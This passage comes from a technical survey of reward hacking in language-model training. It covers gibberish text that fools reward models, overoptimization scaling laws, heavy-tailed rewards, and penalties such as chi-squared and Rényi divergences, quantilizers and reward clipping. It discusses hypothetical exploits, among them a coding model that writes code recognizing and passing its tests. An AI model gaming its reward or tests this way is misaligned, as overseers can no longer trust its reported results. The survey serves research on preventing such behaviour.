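With $L$ = 1,340, the string would need a reward 52 standard deviations above average to qualify. The string found by the search scored 2.57 points above average, so it would qualify only if ordinary rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05.

This doesn't settle the matter for Starling. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say that stronger methods might find higher rewards. The probability of one string also understates the combined probability of all strings that exploit the same weakness, just as the probability of "Sure" can understate the probability of complying.

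In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found much higher scores on a much better reward model. Their method, TOMPA, uses reinforcement learning to train language models to produce meaningless text with a high reward. Their main target was the same Skywork model whose top scores had fitted a normal curve. That model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They tested two versions of the attack on it and on a related model built on Qwen3-8B, using 100 test prompts.

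| Text scored | Average reward, Llama-based model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Average reward, Qwen-based model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Sampling random tokens misses this weakness because nearly all gibberish gets a low score and only particular patterns get a high one. A sample of 30,000 random sequences could easily look light-tailed even though such patterns exist. Some patterns must also be nearly complete to score high. In one version of the attack, cutting the text from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 reduced the average reward from above 30 to about 7.

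TOMPA does not show that the reward is heavy-tailed, because that depends on how likely an ordinary reference model is to write the gibberish, which the paper does not measure. If the gibberish has an average negative log-probability of one nat per token, a text of 2,048 tokens would need a score 64 standard deviations above average to satisfy the inequality. The figure could be much lower, because much of the gibberish is repetitive and language models predict repeated text well. At 0.1 nats per token, 20 standard deviations would be enough. The best version averaged 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. Whether its scores satisfy the inequality depends on the probability of the gibberish and the spread of ordinary scores for a single prompt, and nobody seems to have published either number for this model.

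The high scores were also typical of the trained policy's outputs. Where the average score was 43.8, the lowest-scoring of eight replies to a prompt averaged 42.8 and the highest 44.5. A policy that always writes gibberish has a very large divergence from an ordinary language model, unlike the policy in the theorems, which almost always behaves normally.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated a version of the attack with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$, a smaller policy and replies of up to 512 tokens. The average of $e^{tU}$ grew faster with $t$ than it would for normally distributed rewards, which indicates that high rewards were more common. The policy still exploited the target model despite the penalty. The target model's reward kept rising as the KL divergence grew, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

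Both experiments make this easier than ordinary training would. They transform the policy's text so that even the untrained policy's replies are gibberish to the reward model. The penalty then measures only how far the policy moves from one kind of gibberish to another. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would first have to stop writing intelligible text, which would also increase the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the tails of rewards during training, whereas the theorems concern rewards under the reference model.

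### Decline without heavy tails

Optimizing a reward can go wrong even when the reward isn't heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues provided the standard evidence in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judges would have been too expensive for tracking true performance, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

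The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas described it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ from data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. Reinforcement learning ran to much larger divergences.

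Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$. It returns to zero at twice that $d$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak, so it declines more slowly, if the formula holds that far out.

The gold score declined less with larger proxies. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but improved with more data beyond that. A larger policy started with a better gold score than a smaller one, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence, so the location of the peak seems to depend mainly on the proxy.

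Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, a stronger penalty gave the policy more proxy reward at a given divergence but no measurable gain in gold score. The penalty's only benefit was to limit how far the policy moved, as stopping the run earlier would. They warn that the lack of gain may depend on the training settings.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because a fixed share of every proxy gain would then be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving away from the texts the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. This example fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation that error depends on utility, because the longest answers have both the largest error and a lower true value.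 They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that a large error would not come with low utility.

More direct evidence of dependence comes from problems whose answers a program can check. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compared reward-model scores for correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers had the higher average in every setting, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance, which can make them more common among the highest scores. For example, suppose the two kinds are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Among answers scoring above any threshold higher than 3, more than half are then expected to be incorrect.

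| Only scores above | Correct answers that qualify | Incorrect answers that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

Above a score of 6, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 110 to 1, although both distributions are light-tailed. If a developer drew more samples and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy would rise and then fall. In the paper's experiments, theory predicted the number of samples at which accuracy peaked.

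*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the models' GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Discouraging long answers did not stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

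Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful amount of divergence depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses suitable. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

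$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root limit for light tails. The other part comes from the data:

1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest.
2. On average, at most $2pM$ of those responses suit a given prompt.
3. The best of $m$ independent normal rewards is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above average, so even perfect knowledge of these responses would give no more.

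With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ brings no further gain, but it does no harm in the model because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data. The model therefore predicts a plateau, and a decline would require a proxy with worse errors.

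To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and either took the one with the highest proxy score or reweighted all of them as the optimal KL-regularized policy would. The highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation across all settings. $\ln M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better for the larger ones, which were trained on labels without noise.

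These results support light tails for ordinary outputs. They provide little evidence about rare exploits, because both methods choose only among 8,192 samples from the reference model. An output with a probability of one in a billion would almost never be among them.

### Pass/fail and open-ended rewards

In RLVR the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs that the policy produces with total probability $q$ then contribute at most $q$ to the average reward, however rare they were under the reference model. In the power-law example, a policy gained 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats by producing extreme outputs once in 100,000 samples. With a reward of 0 or 1, outputs produced that often add at most 0.00001 to the average, and no policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats can gain more than about 0.012.

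Training can still favor a pivotal decision, because the decision affects many outputs. Suppose a coding model solves 60% of its tasks honestly, but in 1% of outputs it writes code that recognizes the tests and always passes them. Raising the frequency of that decision to 99% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.5 nats and lifts the pass rate from 60.4% to 99.6%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the minimum penalty is 0.0045, about 1/87 of the 0.392 gain in pass rate. The objective therefore strongly favors the change unless honest solutions improve first.

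A bounded reward also doesn't limit how bad a passing output can be. If a program passes the tests but occasionally destroys data, the reward neither encourages nor discourages that damage.

Kwa and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that trades stocks. Profit is the natural reward, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping each day's profit to the range from −1 to 1 would remove the heavy tail, but larger gains and losses would then count only as 1 or −1. A strategy that gains 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other would have an average clipped reward of 0.98, nearly the maximum, while losing about 9 a day on average. Clipping may do no harm when the raw score isn't what the designers want anyway. Reinforcement learning on Atari games commonly clips changes in score to between −1 and 1.

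Engagement measures, such as how often people share a post, plausibly have heavy tails too, since a few posts spread enormously. A reward that is a ratio can also have a heavy tail. Suppose a program's reward is the factor by which it speeds up a calculation. If its measured running time can come arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of a speedup above $x$ may fall only like $1/x$, which is a heavier tail than the $x^{-3}$ used in the examples above. A program could get a very large speedup by skipping the calculation and returning at once. No published study seems to have measured the tails of rewards like these for a language model in training.

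Catastrophic Goodhart depends on the tail of the average reward for each choice available to the policy, which can be light even when recorded profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose a lottery ticket pays a million with a probability of one in a million. The policy can decide whether to buy the ticket but can't make winning more likely, so buying it is worth only 1 on average. Similarly, the tail of average rewards may be light if all the extreme profits come from luck in the market, but it may be heavy if some come from actions the agent can repeat, such as exploiting an error in the profit calculation.

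A lucky sample can still distort training. If one output in a batch happens to get a very large reward, the update reinforces it, even if similar outputs score poorly on average. GRPO limits this effect by rescaling rewards within each group. In a group of 16, a single reward of a million among zeros gets the same boost as a single correct answer among wrong ones. Within one group, an unbounded reward therefore can't affect the update more than a pass/fail reward can, though the rare output still has to be sampled before training can reinforce it.

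### Whether training finds the rare outputs

Policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, change the probabilities of outputs they have sampled. The simplest case is a model with a separate logit for every output. The gradient of the average reward on the logit of output $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(U(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big).$$

An output with a reward of 1,000 and a probability of one in a billion has a gradient of only about one millionth, even if the gradient is computed exactly. When the gradient is estimated from samples, such an output usually contributes nothing because it is not sampled. The roughly 5.3 million outputs of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would have about a 0.5% chance of including it even once, if its probability stayed the same.

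The probability of an extreme output can rise during training, however, because a language model shares its parameters across outputs, so reinforcing one output also makes similar ones more likely. Suppose the extreme output requires 30 separate choices, and the reference model makes each of them half the time. All 30 occur together about once in a billion outputs. If each choice also raises the reward a little on its own, training can favor all of them long before the model first produces the complete combination.

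| Probability of each choice | Probability of all 30 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | One in 1.1 billion | 0 |
| 60% | One in 4.5 million | 0.6 |
| 70% | One in 44,000 | 2.5 |
| 80% | One in 800 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 4% | 11.0 |
| 99% | 74% | 19.1 |

Once each choice has reached 70% probability, a run the size of R1-Zero's would sample the full combination many times, and training could then reinforce it directly through its extreme reward. If only the full combination is rewarded, training can't learn the choices gradually and will almost certainly miss the combination.

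The gradual route also produces far more divergence than the policies in the theorems do. To become one of those policies, a policy would have to make the extreme output fairly common while learning it, then make it rare again. Making it rare again would reduce the KL penalty, but no experiment appears to have observed this step. In this example, a hard limit of 1 nat could block the route before the combination became common enough to find.

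TOMPA's training record is the closest thing to evidence on whether training discovers high-reward patterns gradually. For the version that reached 43.8, the average reward before training was −18.2, and 1.1% of replies scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The average rose above GPT-5's during training, and by the end every reply scored higher than GPT-5's answer. The learning rate and the group size of eight were ordinary for GRPO. Random tokens never beat GPT-5's answers in the same tests, so optimization found patterns that random sampling had missed.

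That run started from gibberish, with no penalty for moving away from it. About one reply in 90 already beat GPT-5, and each step's training data contained 512 replies, so the policy had some successes to learn from. The run shows that a reward model's score can guide a policy to extreme rewards step by step, but it does not show whether a policy that begins with fluent text would get there in a similar way.

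Decisions such as whether to refuse or comply are much easier to discover, because even a choice with a 1% probability appears often enough for training to reinforce it early.

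## Penalties and reward designs that restrain rare changes

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so rare, extreme changes add little to it. A penalty that grows faster with the ratio discourages such changes more strongly. Such a penalty does much less to keep a model from switching from refusal to compliance, because raising compliance from 1% to 99% need not make any output more than 99 times as likely.

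Most of the proposals below keep the reference model and change how they measure the policy's distance from it. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator changes the reference model instead. Clipping the reward and regularizing its gradient don't measure distance.

### Charging more for large density ratios

Write $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ for the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w] - 1,$$

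and the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w^{\alpha-1}\big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 2$ it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so limiting one also limits the other. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so limiting it at $\alpha = \infty$ caps how many times more likely any output can become.

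The table compares four changes. The first three rows give minimums, which the policy reaches by keeping relative probabilities the same within each group, as it does for KL. The last row is the earlier example of drift between synonyms.

| Change | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) | Log of the largest density ratio | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare output, from one in a billion to one in a thousand | 0.013 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
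| Compliance, from 1% to 99% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 97 |
| Requests for confirmation, from 5% to 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Drift of wording over 500 tokens | 4.9 | 9.7 | 65.5 | 16,000 |

The order-2 penalty is over 500 times the KL penalty for the rare output, but almost equal to it for the reversed refusal. It also misses the lost requests for confirmation, because dropping a behavior makes the remaining outputs only slightly more likely. It penalizes harmless drift more than KL does. An order-2 limit of 4.6 nats allows the reversed refusal but rules out the drift, and any cap on the density ratio tight enough to be useful would also rule out the drift.

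An order-2 penalty does restrain partial changes to a common behavior more than KL does. With a limit of 1 nat, if the reference model fails 1% of the time, the policy can fail up to 36% of the time under KL but only 14% at order 2. If the reference model fails once in a billion times, the maximum is 5.9% under KL and 0.004% at order 2.

Training software has to estimate these divergences from samples, and higher orders depend even more on outputs the samples may miss. In the first row, a batch of 128 outputs misses the rare one 88% of the time, and the order-2 estimate is then about zero instead of 6.9. The problem partly corrects itself, because when a sample with an extreme reward does appear, the penalty also includes its density ratio.

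If the objective subtracts $\beta\chi^2$ itself instead of its logarithm, the reward needed to change a decision also changes. For an event that earns $\Delta$ more reward than the alternative, the optimal policy raises its probability from $p$ to $q$ when

$$\Delta = \frac{2\beta(q-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

| Change in probability | Reward difference needed with KL | Reward difference needed with chi-squared |
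|---|---|---|
| 50% to 99% | 4.6β | 3.9β |
| 1% to 99% | 9.2β | 198β |
| One in a million to 99% | 18.4β | About 2,000,000β |

With $\beta = 0.001$ and a reward between 0 and 1, the chi-squared penalty would keep a behavior that starts at one in a million below about one in 2,000. A behavior that starts at 1% would still reach 99% if it earned an extra 0.2. The earlier coding model that recognized its tests gained 0.4 over honest attempts, so this objective would still favor cheating unless the honest solutions improved. The penalty would also hold a rare correct solution to the same one-in-2,000 limit as a rare exploit.

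### Which order is enough

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues showed that a heavy-tailed reward can rise without limit at almost no KL divergence. Whether a Rényi limit prevents this depends on its order and on the tail. For a nonnegative reward, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \le e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha/\alpha}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[U^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

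The right-hand side is finite if the reference model's reward has a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. A power law $x^{-a}$ has finite moments only below order $a$, so the requirement is $\alpha/(\alpha-1) < a$. For $a > 1$, rearranging gives

$$\alpha > \frac{a}{a-1}.$$

| Tail exponent $a$ | Order must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |

A divergence of lower order still allows the original exploit. Suppose a policy raises the probability of rewards above $t$ from $t^{-a}$ to $c/t$. The extreme outputs then contribute $c^\alpha t^{a(\alpha-1)-\alpha}$ to the average of $w^\alpha$ under the reference model. If $\alpha$ is below $a/(a-1)$, the exponent of $t$ is negative and the divergence vanishes as $t$ grows, as it does for KL. Chi-squared ($\alpha = 2$) therefore fails for a tail of $x^{-2}$ or heavier. Lognormal and stretched exponential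 rewards have finite moments of every order, so any order above 1 is enough.

For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler bound. If the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference model, no policy can raise its average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With the $x^{-3}$ power law, a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, equivalent to an order-2 Rényi divergence of 5.7 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats for one of the policies described earlier. The same inequality limits how far true utility can fall if its variance is finite.

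### The optimal policy under a Rényi limit

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on heavy-tailed rewards supplied the mutual-information example earlier, derive the policy with the highest average reward under a Rényi limit. If the limit is loose enough, the policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs. Otherwise it uses the whole limit, and its density ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{\big(U(y)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(U-t)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}\big]},$$

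where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and the threshold $t$ is chosen to meet the limit exactly. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies probabilities by $e^{U/\beta}$, but this one multiplies them by a power of the reward. Take two outputs that score 1 and 1,000 above the threshold. At order 2 the second gets 1,000 times the density ratio of the first, at order 3 it gets 32 times, and at order 10 only about twice. The price is that the policy never produces an output that scores below $t$, whereas KL-regularized training leaves every output some probability.

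A tight chi-squared limit changes how the policy uses its divergence. Suppose again that $V$ is standard normal and $X$ independently follows the $x^{-3}$ power law. With a chi-squared limit of 0.1, the optimal policy gains about 0.24 in true utility and 0.18 in reward error. Under a KL limit, an ideal optimizer would have used almost all of its divergence to make extreme errors more likely. Under the chi-squared limit, which is of order 2, small gains are split between utility and error in proportion to their variances, and here utility has a slightly larger variance.

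The advantage disappears when the limit is loose. At about 15 nats of order-2 divergence, the threshold in this example is near 100, the average error is around 300, and utility has risen by only 0.02. A Rényi limit of high enough order prevents unlimited reward at negligible divergence, but a developer still has to keep the limit small.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the gain for rewards on their $\theta$ scale, where lower values mean heavier tails. For any policy,

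$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \le C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

where $C$ measures the spread of the reward and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on the order and the tail. The bound is useful for its growth rate, because the gain can rise only as a power of the divergence. As a number it is very loose. With $\theta = 1/2$ and order 2, the stated constants allow a gain of about $335C$ even at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero. The bound also doesn't cover power laws.

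### Training with amplified rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. They used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters for the proxy reward and a stronger one with 1.7 billion parameters to approximate true performance. They kept $\beta$ at 1 and compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

To make the tails heavy, they raised the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but exaggerates the extremes. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores have tails like a normal distribution's, a power of 8 gives the new ones $\theta = 1/4$.

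With the KL penalty and amplified scores, the stronger model's score rose, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. With orders of 2 and above, the stronger model's score typically rose and leveled off. Another experiment, with heavy-tailed noise added to the reward, showed similar stability. But its setup lists only orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL run for comparison.

The researchers also ran the TOMPA gibberish attack with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. The scores from the target model and the separate reward model rose together and leveled off, whereas under KL they had diverged. Extreme rewards were also less common, especially at order 4. However, the separate model was scoring text that was gibberish from the start, so its steady score doesn't mean the answers were good.

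Comparing the penalties at equal $\beta$ is unfair because Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1. Some of the stability may come from policies moving less, which a larger KL coefficient or earlier stopping could also achieve. A fairer test would compare the stronger model's scores at equal KL, or tune the coefficient separately for each penalty.

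The experiments have other limits. The models are small, a second reward model can have its own errors, and each evaluation used 128 prompts, with the divergence estimated on only 16. Training sampled only four answers per prompt. With groups that small, GRPO's usual rescaling would put even the most extreme reward only about 1.7 standard deviations above the group's average, so the heavy tail may have affected the updates much less than it affected the raw rewards.

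### Chi-squared preference optimization

Another argument for chi-squared is that it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the reference model. The error is small on average over the reference model's outputs, because those are the outputs that people compared to train the reward model. If the root-mean-square error there is $\varepsilon$, the average error on the policy's outputs is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. KL gives no comparable bound. For the rare output in the first table, the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, but the chi-squared bound allows the error to grow 32-fold.

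*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method, χPO, on this idea. DPO treats $\beta \ln w$ as the reward that a policy implies for an output, then fits those implied rewards to human preferences. χPO uses $\beta(w + \ln w)$ instead, which corresponds to a penalty of chi-squared plus KL. The KL part keeps every output's probability above zero, which the derivation needs. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal density ratio is at most about $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these bounds are about 21 and 485 million.

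In one example from the χPO paper, the reference model gives half its probability to a decent response worth 0.5. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. There is a good chance that neither appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, with $n$ = 10,000 and $\beta$ = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy chooses the worthless response about 69% of the time. With the χPO penalty, the policy chooses it about 0.05% of the time and almost always gives the decent response.

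The formal guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with $\beta$ chosen to suit $\pi'$, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)\big)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can choose from and $c$ depends on the range of the rewards. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs are common enough under the reference model. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy in the whole set.

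One limitation of the guarantee is that its constant $c$ grows exponentially with the reward range. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't cover heavy tails, and it assumes that every response has a single underlying value. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which can be circular.

One experiment tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

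| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO degrades much less when the coefficient $\beta$ is small or training is long. But the comparison again uses equal $\beta$, at which χPO's policies had a much lower KL divergence.

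### Penalizing the states a policy visits

An agent that acts over many steps can change its situation drastically through small changes to each action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the policy's distribution of visited states and actions and the reference model's. In their simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference model in its actions, yet blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

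Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the states and actions that the reference model visits. Rescale both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average remainder by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.
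3. If the policy raises the proxy by $g$, the rest of the gain must come from the true reward, which therefore rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement when the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. The power-law policy that gained 15 points with 0.0003 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so the bound could guarantee an improvement only if the correlation exceeded about 0.9999985.

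Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak and derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $r$:

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

They train the policy to maximize this quantity and report higher worst-case returns than the original method across five environments. Their bound is tighter, but a little algebra shows that both bounds become positive under the same condition, $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the new bound guarantees improvement only for policies that the older one already covers. Both also need an estimate of $r$, which developers can't measure without the true reward.

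Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, choosing the best coefficient for each. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference model | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
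|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

For glucose, nearly all the improvement comes from penalizing visited states, and replacing KL with chi-squared adds little. The grid is the clearest case for chi-squared. In RLHF, a model that writes one reply to a prompt takes a single action, so measuring divergence by actions or by visited states gives the same result. Chi-squared beat KL there by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, though the chi-squared results varied less.

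Measuring visited states adds a second network to training. This network learns to distinguish states the policy visits from states the reference model visits, and its output estimates the density ratio. The penalty's accuracy depends on that estimate, which is likely to be worst for states that either model rarely visits.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

A cap on the density ratio can prevent any output from becoming more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference model. With this cap, the policy with the highest average proxy reward samples from the top fraction $q$ of the reference model's outputs, ranked by that reward, and keeps their relative probabilities. Taylor proposed this kind of policy in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives to their own approach.

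The cap limits every kind of harm. A quantilizer's outputs cause at most $1/q$ times as much damage on average as the reference model's, whatever the errors in the reward. With $q$ = 1%, an event that the reference model produces once in a million times happens at most once in 10,000. But the cap doesn't protect against an event that the reference model already produces 1% of the time. For example, a quantilizer can comply with a dangerous request every time if the complying replies are the top-scoring 1%.

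Per-step caps also multiply over a long task. An agent that draws from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times more likely.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. Zhang and colleagues show that its Rényi divergence is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1},$$

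which is never more than $\ln n$. For $n$ = 1,000, the bound is 6.2 nats at order 2 and the cap is 6.9 at every order, compared with a KL bound of 5.9. Best-of-$n$ therefore can't hide a large density ratio behind a small KL. For the same cap of 1,000, a quantilizer gets slightly more reward, with an average of 15 in the power-law example compared with 13.5 for best-of-1,000.

Both methods select from the reference model's outputs instead of training a policy. Best-of-1,000 generates and scores a thousand answers for each one it returns, and a quantilizer needs about as many samples to find its top 0.1%. Neither can make an answer common if the reference model would almost never write it. This restriction provides the guarantee, but it also rules out much of what developers want from reinforcement learning.

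### Clipping the reward

Bounding the reward removes its heavy tail. If rewards lie in a range of width $B$, Pinsker's inequality limits any policy's gain in expected reward to $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the power-law example, clipping rewards to the range from 1 to 11 would limit the gain at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats to about 0.12, compared with 15 without clipping.

The objection to clipping is that it misrepresents goals that really are heavy-tailed. It can hide a rare ruinous loss, as in the stock-trading example, and it can also undervalue a long shot. Suppose one research strategy always produces a result worth 5, and another produces a result worth 10,000 once in a hundred attempts and otherwise nothing. The second is worth 20 times as much on average. With rewards clipped at 10, the second averages 0.1 while the first still averages 5, so training would favor the worse strategy.

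Clipping is easier to justify when extreme scores have no meaning. In the TOMPA experiments, GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. Capping the reward at that score would have removed the gibberish's advantage over a typical good answer, and a penalty for departing from a fluent reference model would then have favored the good answer. However, the capped reward would no longer distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

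The cap has to be near the range of ordinary scores. In the earlier example, capping errors at 1,000 still led to a policy that produced errors close to that cap most of the time. Even a tight cap does not prevent a reversed refusal that earns an ordinary amount of extra reward.

### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the policy free to move and steer it away from places where the reward changes steeply. Their objective is

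$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To approximate the penalty's own gradient, the method computes the reward gradient, takes a small step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This requires a second gradient calculation for each update.

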